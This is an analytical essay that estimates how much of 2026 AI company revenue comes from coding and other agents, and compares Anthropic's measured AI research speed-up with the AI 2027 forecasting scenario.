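SpaceX and Anthropic pay each other. Anthropic leases computers from SpaceX, and SpaceX pays Anthropic for Grok Build customers' use of Claude, which may run on some of those same computers. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The segment includes the computing that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Cursor's $608 million was only 8% of the total, so the increase is weak evidence about demand for coding tools.

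### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot was the larger of the two tools at first. It introduced AI autocomplete in code editors in 2021 and had a run rate of $400 million in November 2024, about six times Cursor's, according to Sacra. That figure is two years old and doesn't show whether Copilot kept pace with Cursor in 2026.

GitHub began offering Claude in Copilot in 2024, and customers can also choose GPT and Gemini models. An employer might pay Microsoft the same fee whichever model its programmers pick, but their choice determines which AI company gets the API revenue.

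The $550 million that Anthropic would have earned from Copilot in 2025 is more than Copilot's entire run rate at the end of 2024, so Copilot would have had to grow a lot or Microsoft would have had to subsidize it heavily. The second large customer could also have been Microsoft as a whole, with Copilot as one of several products using Claude. It is therefore less certain that Copilot was one of the two customers than that Cursor was, since Cursor's 2025 revenue fits the payment fairly well.

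Copilot's use of OpenAI's models may add little to OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling those models on its Azure cloud. The Information reports that a revised agreement in spring 2026 ended that requirement. If the same terms apply when Microsoft uses the models in its own products, OpenAI earns no API revenue when a Copilot customer picks GPT, but Anthropic earns some when a customer picks Claude.

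API revenue is better evidence of what coding agents are worth to employers when the tool company charges its customers by use. If an engineer gives Copilot's agents three times as much work, the model costs triple. Microsoft has to absorb the increase under a flat seat fee, but can pass it on to the employer under metered charges. Anthropic receives the same amount either way if use stays the same, but an employer who sees the cost of each job might cancel the ones that aren't worth it.

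### Evidence from a survey and from token counts

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the survey found that Anthropic received 40% of the companies' spending on language models and 54% of their spending on models for coding.

These two shares put a limit on how much of the spending went to coding, provided that both measure dollars at the same companies. If coding made up a share s of all spending, and Anthropic had a share n of the spending on everything else, then

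0.54s + n(1 − s) = 0.40, so s = (0.40 − n) / (0.54 − n).

If Anthropic sold nothing outside coding, n is zero and coding made up 74% of spending, which is the maximum. If Anthropic had 20% of the other spending, coding made up 59%, and at 30% it made up 42%. The survey is therefore consistent with coding being either a large minority or a clear majority of spending. It also covers only US companies, dates from a year before the end of the period, and comes from a firm that gains if investors think well of Anthropic.

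Token counts are more recent but an even less direct measure of revenue. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model processes. The investor Tomasz Tunguz used its data to show that use of xAI's models grew between August and November 2025 to nearly 6 trillion tokens a week, rivaling Anthropic and OpenAI. By April 2026, the popularity of xAI's models on OpenRouter had collapsed.

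Token counts don't measure revenue. At $4 per million, 6 trillion tokens a week would bring in $24 million, but at a hypothetical price of $0.20 per million, they would bring in $1.2 million. A count of tokens by model developer also doesn't separate coding from other work. The sample consists of people who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, and it leaves out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon. Still, the rise and fall of xAI's models suggests that many developers change suppliers within months, as FutureSearch expected.

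### How much API revenue is coding sold through other companies

Anthropic's accounts put rough limits on the answer. The table compares possible payments from Cursor and Copilot with Anthropic's consumption revenue, which was $3.8 billion in 2025 and $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Since no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's total revenue in those nine months, payments from Copilot can't have exceeded $3.3 billion.

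| Period | Assumption | Payments to Anthropic | Share of consumption revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cursor and Copilot were the two customers at 12% each | $1.1 billion | 29% |
| January to September 2026 | Cursor spent half its revenue on Claude, without Copilot | $1.3 billion | 5% |
| January to September 2026 | Cursor spent all its revenue on Claude, without Copilot | $2.5 billion | 10% |
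| January to September 2026 | The same, with Copilot at its limit | $5.8 billion | 22% |

The two tools thus probably supplied more than a quarter of Anthropic's metered revenue in 2025 and clearly less than a quarter in 2026. The last row is an extreme case, because Cursor also had to pay other suppliers and run Composer, and nothing suggests that Copilot was close to the 10% limit. Smaller coding tools would add to the total. The best guess for 2026 seems to be about a tenth of Anthropic's metered revenue, with a wide margin of error.

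Resold coding would make up a larger share if the total excluded metered use of Claude Code and included only sales to companies that build their own software on Claude. For instance, if Claude Code and other Anthropic products supplied a third of consumption revenue, a 10% share for resold coding would rise to 15%. However, some of what Cursor and Copilot buy goes to autocomplete and short questions, which are not agent work.

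There is no similar list of large customers for OpenAI, but Cursor is too small for resale through it to explain much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's growth in 2026. Cursor's revenue in the first nine months of the year was about $2.5 billion, less than 5% of the roughly $56 billion that the two companies took in together. Anthropic's consumption revenue in those nine months was $22.5 billion higher than in all of 2025, and even in the extreme case, Cursor and Copilot account for only $4.7 billion of the increase. Most of the new metered spending came from customers who bought Claude for their own use or built other products on it.

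## Agents for customer service and office work

FutureSearch's breakdown lists five kinds of agent work. Among the four besides software engineering, customer service has the clearest revenue figures. Salesforce and the startup Sierra sell agents that answer customers' questions and carry out requests. Their latest figures total about $1.9 billion a year, less than half of what Cursor alone was earning in late summer 2026.

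### Agentforce and Sierra

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer relations, calls its agents Agentforce. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, puts Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at about $1.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026 and at more than $1.5 billion in the next quarter. Annual recurring revenue is a run rate that includes only charges the seller expects to repeat. The April figure was about three times the figure a year earlier. Salesforce expects revenue of more than $46 billion for the full year, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), so Agentforce is only about 3% of its business.

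There is no later figure for Agentforce because Salesforce, after reporting one for four quarters in a row, left it out of the results it published on December 2. Instead, it gave the number of tasks its AI completed, which rose from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in a quarter. Faisal notes that Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into licences its customers already buy, which makes the agents' revenue harder to separate. He also cites a remark by the news site Semafor that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story. Neither point shows that Agentforce's revenue fell.

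The task count can't replace the revenue figure, because the tasks are very small. Agentforce brought in roughly $340 million between May and July, or 8 to 9 cents for each of the 4 billion tasks. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) describes the count as including AI "agents and features", so some tasks may belong to other products, and Agentforce's revenue per task may be higher. Even at several times that price, a typical task would be something like looking up an order.

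EconoTimes also mentions $3.9 billion in recurring revenue for Agentforce and Data 360 together. More than half of that comes from Data 360, Salesforce's product for combining a company's customer data, so counting the full amount as agent revenue would overstate agent revenue by a factor of about 2.6.

Sierra sells only agents. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, founded it with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Its annual recurring revenue has passed $400 million in just over two and a half years, according to Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026). 杨 (2026) reports in *Sierra 完成 17.5 亿美元 F 轮融资，估值达 300 亿美元* that Sierra added more than $150 million of this in the third quarter. If it ended the quarter near $400 million, its recurring revenue grew by about 60% in three months.

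Investors are valuing Sierra at $30 billion, almost double its valuation in May (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*). That is about 75 times its recurring revenue, while Anthropic's offering price valued Anthropic at about 19 times its estimated run rate. Investors apparently expect customer service agents to bring in much more money than they do now.

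### Paying per conversation or per solved case

Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at a list price of $2 per conversation. In 2025 it added an option to pay 10 cents per action. Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a solved problem, a paid insurance claim or a subscriber who decides not to cancel. Sierra doesn't state its price per outcome.

A hypothetical example shows how the two methods differ. An employer pays customer service workers $30 an hour, and each answers six calls an hour, so a call costs $5. The employer then sends 100 calls to an AI agent, and its staff take the calls the agent can't resolve. Without the agent, the 100 calls would cost $500.

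| Pricing | Calls the agent solves | Seller's revenue | Staff cost for the rest | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | 50 | $200 | $250 | $450 |
| $2 per conversation | 80 | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| $2 per solved case | 50 | $100 | $250 | $350 |
| $2 per solved case | 80 | $160 | $100 | $260 |

If the employer pays per conversation, it bears the risk that the agent fails. The agent saves money only if its price per conversation is less than the cost of a call handled by a person multiplied by the share of calls the agent solves. If a person's call costs $5 and the agent solves half of its calls, the price must be below $2.50. If the employer pays per solved case, the seller bears the risk, and its revenue rises as the agent improves, even if the number of calls stays the same. A seller that charges for each human service worker who uses its software loses revenue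 when its own agent makes some of those workers unnecessary.

Outcome pricing is closer to FutureSearch's idea of wage-based prices than anything Anthropic or OpenAI charges for coding. The buyer can compare $2 with the $5 it would pay a person, and doesn't need to know how many tokens the agent used. If models get cheaper, Sierra keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower price. But how much a seller can charge depends on local wages. A company that already pays $1.50 per call in a lower-wage country would lose money at $2 per solved case.

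Low wages also keep the revenue small. *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract with the US insurer Guardian Life. In the example above, a person working 1,700 hours a year would answer about 10,000 calls, so Guardian's million calls would be the work of about 100 people. At $2 a call, Sierra would earn at most $2 million a year from the contract, so it would need 200 such contracts to reach $400 million.

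An agent that fully replaced one of those workers would bring in about $20,000 a year. Anthropic earns nearly as much, up to $18,000, from one of the heaviest Claude Code users on a company plan, and that user remains employed. A dollar of customer service revenue may therefore represent more replaced labor than a dollar of coding revenue. The $2 price is a guess for Sierra, but the general point would hold at $1 or $3.

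### Claude Cowork, ChatGPT Work and Dots

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents for office work that they developed partly from their coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. It can read a user's files, operate applications on their computer and carry out multi-step tasks. It may write code along the way, but the user doesn't have to see it.

Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", according to a passage in Anthropic's filing that Rijo quotes, but Anthropic gives no revenue for Cowork. Cowork also had an easier start than Claude Code. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when Cowork came out, was higher than in all of 2025, so many more existing customers could try it.

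Even if Cowork's revenue had grown as fast after launch as Claude Code's did, it would be a small part of Anthropic's business. Claude Code took nine months to pass a run rate of $1 billion. Cowork had been out for nine months in October 2026, when Sacra estimated Anthropic's total run rate at $80 billion, so the same revenue would be little more than 1% of the total. To supply 10%, Cowork would have to earn about eight times as much as Claude Code did at that age. This seems unlikely because Enterprise users without Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month in the third quarter, though that average may have risen since.

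Sacra reports that Anthropic began merging Cowork with the Claude chatbot in September, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Revenue from the two products will be as hard to separate as revenue from OpenAI's Chat and Work modes.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that collects information from a customer's applications, turns it into documents, spreadsheets or presentations, and can work on a project for hours. It can also repeat a job on a schedule, such as updating slides whenever colleagues post new messages. OpenAI claims its finance staff used the product to cut month-end accounting and forecasting from days to hours. As with Codex, longer tasks use more of a plan's allowance, and companies can give employees extra credits. ChatGPT Work can therefore add to both subscription and consumption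 revenue.

Dots, which OpenAI introduced on September 29, are AI agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and can be reached through Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI first offered them only on its more expensive plans, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on December 2 (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's examples of their use include spotting an increase in an internet bill and looking for an apartment. Dots are assistants in FutureSearch's sense, and the Plus plan's price of $240 a year isn't based on a worker's salary.

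### Users of OpenAI's agents

The number of people using OpenAI's agents grew very quickly after ChatGPT Work came out. The available counts combine it with Codex.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | More than 5 million a week, about 20% of them knowledge workers | Codex |
| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late September | More than 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

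The June figures are from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which separates knowledge workers from developers. The July figure is from 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, which attributes most of that month's increase to ChatGPT Work. The September figure is from Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

The agents gained 25 million users in about ten weeks. There probably aren't that many new programmers, so most of the new users must be using the agents for other things. But 35 million users is only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly total, and some of them pay nothing because the desktop application includes both agents on the free plan. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion in both September and November, so if office agents were bringing in a lot of new money that autumn, other revenue must have fallen by about as much.

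When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, more than a million of Codex's weekly users were already using it for work other than software development. Codex revenue, like Claude Code's, therefore doesn't all come from coding.

### The gap between coding and other work

Companies might pay a lot for legal agents because lawyers are expensive. Harvey, a startup whose software helps lawyers with research and drafting, announced in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. Anthropic now offers a competing product, Claude for Legal, but hasn't published that product's revenue.

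The table compares agents and AI tools for other work with coding products at roughly the same time.

| Period | Other work | Coding | Coding revenue as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Harvey, $0.1 billion | Cursor, about $0.5 billion | 5 |
| Spring 2026 | Agentforce, about $1.2 billion | Cursor, $2.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Summer 2026 | Agentforce, over $1.5 billion | Cursor, $4.0–4.6 billion | about 3 |
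| Autumn 2026 | Sierra, over $0.4 billion | Cursor, about $4.6 billion | about 11 |
| Latest figures combined | Agentforce and Sierra, about $1.9 billion | Cursor and Claude Code, about $19 billion | about 10 |

The last row assumes that Claude Code still supplied 18% of Anthropic's run rate in October, as it did in February, and uses Agentforce's July figure. If Agentforce's revenue had grown by 80% in the following quarter, as fast as Salesforce's task count, the two customer service products would have had about $3.1 billion in combined revenue, and the multiple would be 6 instead of 10.

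The gap of six to ten times covers only the products in the table, so it doesn't show how much more employers spend on AI for coding than on AI for everything else. The table leaves out other customer service companies, as well as Codex and GitHub Copilot on the coding side. A bigger omission is the work Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers do with general-purpose products. If 40% of Anthropic's $80 billion run rate came from work other than coding, that would be $32 billion, about 17 times the revenue of Agentforce and Sierra combined. Much of it would be for chatbot answers and text processing, but some would be for agents that customers built themselves. Coding is clearly ahead among products sold as agents for a particular occupation, but the size of its lead in total spending is much less clear.

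### Why coding came first

One explanation is that a computer can test code. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again before a person looks at the result. A market analysis or a contract summary usually has no such test, so someone has to read it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academics, describes software as "comparatively easy to verify", though as background and not as a result of the study.

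Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a task with no automatic test of the agent's work. A researcher named Hall had Codex update an earlier paper with new data, analyses and figures. A graduate student he hired to check the work by hand found that the agent had missed some of the data and coded some of it incorrectly. Hall concluded that an expert had to supervise the agent closely. An employer in this situation would have to pay for both the agent and the expert, which limits what the agent is worth.

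Customer service fits this explanation fairly well. Companies can easily record whether a subscriber cancelled or a claim was paid, and they could hardly charge by outcome if they couldn't. This might partly explain Sierra's fast growth. But these outcomes are known only after the agent has dealt with the customer, who may leave after a wrong answer. A coding agent can retry a failed test many times with little harm.

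Another explanation is that programmers adopt new software early. Johnston and colleagues studied companies outside OpenAI and measured the share of each person's output tokens that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. The share averaged 26.8% for engineers, 15.2% for data analysts and similar specialists, and 1.9% for employees in legal roles. Most of the difference between roles comes from how many people use Codex at all. Codex produced 17.6% of the legal staff's combined tokens, so a few of them must have been using it heavily.

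These shares show who adopted Codex first, but not whether programmers led because of their own habits or because OpenAI built the product for them. The later growth is more informative. In June, OpenAI reported that knowledge workers were still a minority of Codex users, but that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

Access to company systems might also explain part of the gap. A programmer's files are often already in one place, where an agent can read and change them. A sales report may require data from a customer database, old emails and a spreadsheet on a colleague's computer, and the employer has to connect each of these and decide what the agent may see. Codex produced 99.8% of output tokens among OpenAI's own staff, 63.3% among users on company plans and 16.5% among individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption doesn't depend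 only on the model's ability, because people with the same model use it so differently. They think access to files, training and procedures for reviewing the work account for such differences.

OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* offers some support. Companies in the top 10% by AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical companies, and they more often connect agents to their internal information and tools. This is only a correlation, since a company enthusiastic about AI would probably both use it more and put more effort into connecting it.

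The evidence that other work tolerates fewer errors is weaker. A programmer can usually reject or undo a bad change before customers see it, while an agent that sends a wrong refund or a confidential document does harm immediately. OpenAI has its agents ask for approval before sensitive actions, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously. Hall's audit shows that agents make errors in office work, but not that these errors keep companies from buying agents. Showing that would require comparing sales for tasks where mistakes do little harm with sales for tasks where they do a lot.

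If the gap comes mainly from habit and unconnected systems, other occupations should catch up once companies have trained their staff and connected those systems. If it comes mainly from how hard the work is to test, it should persist wherever checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it.

OpenAI's own staff provide a small test of this. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. Legal work didn't become much easier to check in those months, but the tools improved and OpenAI ran training sessions. This suggests that habit and access explain use better than ease of checking does. It is weaker evidence about revenue, because OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff use, while an outside law firm would have to decide whether the same work was worth paying for.

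## AI research automation inside the labs

The most important step in a short-timeline scenario is AI research automation, and a company can automate its research without selling anything. Suppose an AI company charges a customer $10 through its API for a coding job, and its agent uses $4 of computing to do it. If one of the company's own researchers gives the agent the same job, the company still has the $4 cost but earns no revenue. If it is also short of chips, it has to turn a customer away and forgoes $10. The research might pay off later, but only if the company sells the better model that results.

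### What OpenBrain keeps for itself

AI 2027 expresses research automation as a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take. It excludes progress from more computing power, which the scenario treats as the other half of AI progress.

| Model | OpenBrain has it from | Customers can buy it from | Progress multiplier |
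|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Held back | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Held back, with a smaller version in July 2027 | 4 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after several competitors have caught up with its previous public model. It holds Agent-2 back, officially because the model is dangerous, but also to concentrate on its own research. In the first half of 2027, the multiplier on OpenBrain's research speed rises from 2 to 4, while customers can still buy only Agent-1 and its cheaper version.

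In the scenario, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by March 2027, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers would at 30 times their normal speed. These copies bring in no revenue directly. If OpenBrain rented out each one for the $10,000 a month that OpenAI reportedly considered charging for a software development agent, it would earn $24 billion a year, more than a third of the $62.6 billion that FutureSearch assigned to agents.

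The research agents in FutureSearch's forecast would do similar work for paying customers. FutureSearch expected agent revenue to pay for the computing that OpenBrain needs to speed up its own research. A company can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, as OpenBrain does with Agent-1, as long as it divides its chips between the two uses. But the buyers of a very good AI researcher would include the company's rivals. A developer might therefore sell research agents to drug companies and keep the best AI researchers for itself. Revenue from research agents would then understate AI research automation, and the gap would be largest when that automation mattered most.

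### Closing the loop at Anthropic

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's plan to have AI help build its successors "closing the loop", and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that view, Anthropic sells Claude partly to fund the development of its next model.

According to a passage that Rijo quotes from the amended filing, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under this definition, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress in overall capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, thinks Anthropic has already met the definition.

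In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold.

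### METR's estimate of the speed-up

To make its own estimate, METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees, and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to about twice as fast, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

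The result depends on how METR analyzes the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

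Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as a company hiring more researchers, buying more chips or having a few good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an unredacted report might not settle the question.

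### From METR's figures to a speed-up of 1.7

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used METR's figures to estimate how much faster progress is because of AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrive at 1.7 times the historical pace. The figure matches a calculation in which AI contributes 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

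Adding 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8. The choice of formula matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the overall pace. If AI still accounts for 80%, an overall pace of 1.3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2, and an overall pace of 3 gives 2.4. If the figure of 1.4 based on all developers' models is closer to the truth, AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

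Lifland and colleagues put 1.7 five months ahead of AI 2027. The figure isn't directly comparable with the scenario's multiplier, since it covers all progress, including progress from more computing power. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and AI speeds up only that half, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a multiplier m such that

0.5 + 0.5m = 1.7,

so m is 2.4. OpenBrain passes this level around January 2027, when Agent-2 takes over from Agent-1, which would put Anthropic about two months ahead. If algorithms supply only a third of progress, m is 3.1 and the lead is somewhat longer. Anthropic seems to be ahead of the scenario in either case, but the size of the lead depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

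The estimate also surprised the people who made it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had found that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. That comparison covered more than research speed, so both findings can be right. Still, the largest single reason for the change was METR's redacted assessment of one company, which is a narrow basis for it.

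### Why code written by AI is a poor measure

Companies also publicize how much of their work AI does. OpenAI reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of output tokens among its staff. This figure leaves out anything people type themselves, so it is not the share of OpenAI's code that AI writes. Anthropic has published a graph of the share of research and development tasks at different levels of automation, and Lifland and colleagues use it in one of their forecasts.

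Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI wouldn't show how much faster research goes. In a hypothetical project, researchers spend four weeks writing code, three weeks waiting for experiments, and three weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI writes nearly all the code and cuts the coding time to one week, the project takes seven weeks instead of ten, so research is about 1.4 times as fast even though coding is four times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

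Estimates of the coding speed-up vary widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees reported an average speed-up of 4x, compared with 1.25x seven months earlier. In August, Kokotajlo estimated 2x, partly because he thought employees were probably biased towards high answers. A METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labor, including work other than coding.

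Greenblatt's figure equals the AI Futures Project's estimate for overall progress, but it is a much weaker claim because it measures only researchers' productivity. Making researchers 1.7 times as productive doesn't make their experiments run faster, so overall progress speeds up by less. AI 2027 describes an extreme case, in which a huge programming workforce of Agent-3 copies speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold.

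### What Anthropic's computing bill shows

Computing expense might indicate research use better than revenue does, since it at least includes the cost of internal work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Dividing second-quarter revenue by the published revenue-to-expense ratio of 2.08 gives that quarter's expense, and subtracting the result from the total gives the first quarter's.

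| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure expense ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Third | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

If Anthropic had moved many chips from customers to research in the third quarter, the ratio would have fallen, as it did. But it could also have fallen for other reasons, including the expensive computing that Anthropic rented at short notice. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this computing made up about half of the third-quarter expense. If the premium for short notice was about 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts instead of $5.0 billion, and the ratio would have stayed at about 2.08. That premium is hypothetical, and Anthropic may already have rented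 some computing at short notice in the second quarter. The fall is therefore weak evidence of a shift towards research.

Very different splits between serving customers and research can also produce the same total. For example, half of the second-quarter expense could have gone to serving customers and half to research, or $2.8 billion each.

| Assumption about the third quarter | Expense for customers | Expense for research |
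|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers stayed the same | $4.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Research expense stayed the same | $7.1 billion | $2.8 billion |

Research spending more than doubles under the first assumption and doesn't grow at all under the second. Both fit the published totals.

The ratio of revenue to compute costs is also an unreliable sign of research automation when Anthropic is compared with OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in compute costs for 2026, or about $0.88 of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic earned about $1.77 per dollar in the first nine months of the year, twice as much. If a low ratio indicated research automation, Anthropic would be far behind the scenario, but its estimated research speed-up was ahead.

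A useful breakdown would use the categories in AI 2027's chart of OpenBrain's computing: research experiments, AI assistants for staff, training, data generation and deployment to customers. The assistants' share would be the closest measure of AI research automation, especially if Anthropic separated researchers' use from that of its lawyers and sales staff. Experiments and training use many chips even when people do all the research. Chip-hours would be a better unit than dollars, because rental prices change. Anthropic might object that the breakdown would help competitors, as it did with METR's evidence, but even annual percentages would rule out one of the two cases above.

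### How coding revenue pays for research

Revenue from coding still matters to AI research automation because it helps pay for the chips. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, so revenue covered the whole computing bill, including the part for research. Its $567 million operating loss included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The fictional company OpenBrain spends more on computing than it earns in 2026, so it relies on investors even for that expense.

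Anthropic will need much more revenue to meet its future bills. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over many years. If companies cut their spending on coding agents, Anthropic would have less money for research computing or have to raise more from investors. It would also have spare chips, which it could use for research until it had to give them up.

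Coding agents also connect sales and research more directly, because AI companies' own engineers use them. When OpenAI improves Codex for customers, its staff get a better tool for writing the code for experiments and model training. A model that codes well should therefore raise both revenue and research speed, and growth in coding sales is some evidence that the labs' internal tools are improving too.

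The pace of research and revenue growth don't have to rise together. One version of Lifland and colleagues' forecast puts the AI-driven pace of research at Anthropic at 1.2 times the historical rate in May 2026, compared with 1.7 times in November. Between those months, the company's revenue growth slowed sharply.

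## Does the reported mix match the one the scenarios assumed?

The companies' figures appear to match FutureSearch's breakdown closely. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, of which about $13.4 billion came from consumption if the 79% share from the first nine months held for the quarter. Business customers supplied $5 billion, or half, of OpenAI's revenue. Together, these amounts are $18.4 billion, or 68% of the companies' combined revenue of $27.0 billion. In FutureSearch's table for mid-2027, agents account for 66% of the total of the three rows.

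But the two percentages measure different things. The 68% combines Anthropic revenue split by pricing with OpenAI revenue split by buyer, and neither split separates out agents. Anthropic's metered revenue includes text processing, simple customer service bots and sales to customers who broke its rules. OpenAI's business revenue includes ordinary chatbot seats. The other 32% includes some agent revenue, because people use Claude Code on Max plans and Codex on personal ChatGPT plans.

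The companies also count partner sales differently, but this affects the combined share less than what the categories contain does. Anthropic reports these sales gross, and OpenAI reports them partly net. If Anthropic reported net, its revenue would be about 8% lower, with the reduction probably all in metered revenue, and the combined share would be 67%. If OpenAI reported gross, and this added 40% to its revenue as it did in the September restatement, the share would be 72%.

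FutureSearch's own rows allow a fairer comparison with the 68%. Business customers would pay for the agents, the enterprise products and most of the API, which together make up 85% of the projected total for mid-2027, a later date than the 68% covers. If each row had grown at a steady rate from March 2025, agents would have supplied 37% of the combined revenue from agents, enterprise products and consumers in mid-August 2026. Enterprise products would have supplied 30%, bringing the two to 67%, and consumers the remaining 33%.

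The reported mix fits the assumed breakdown only in that consumers supply about a third of the revenue. Even this match depends on averaging two very different companies. Non-consumer sales make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue and 50% of OpenAI's, and they would make up 65% of the combined total if the companies were the same size.

### From 11% to 68%

Counting only coding products gives a much lower figure. If Claude Code still made up 18% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, as it did in February, it brought in $3.0 billion, or 11% of the two companies' combined revenue. This calculation counts Codex revenue as zero because OpenAI hasn't published it.

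| What counts as agent revenue | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Share of combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at its February share, nothing for OpenAI | 3.0 | 11% |
| The same, with Codex at 18% of OpenAI's revenue | 4.8 | 18% |
| 42% of Anthropic's revenue and half of OpenAI's business revenue | 9.6 | 36% |
| All metered revenue at Anthropic and all business revenue at OpenAI | 18.4 | 68% |

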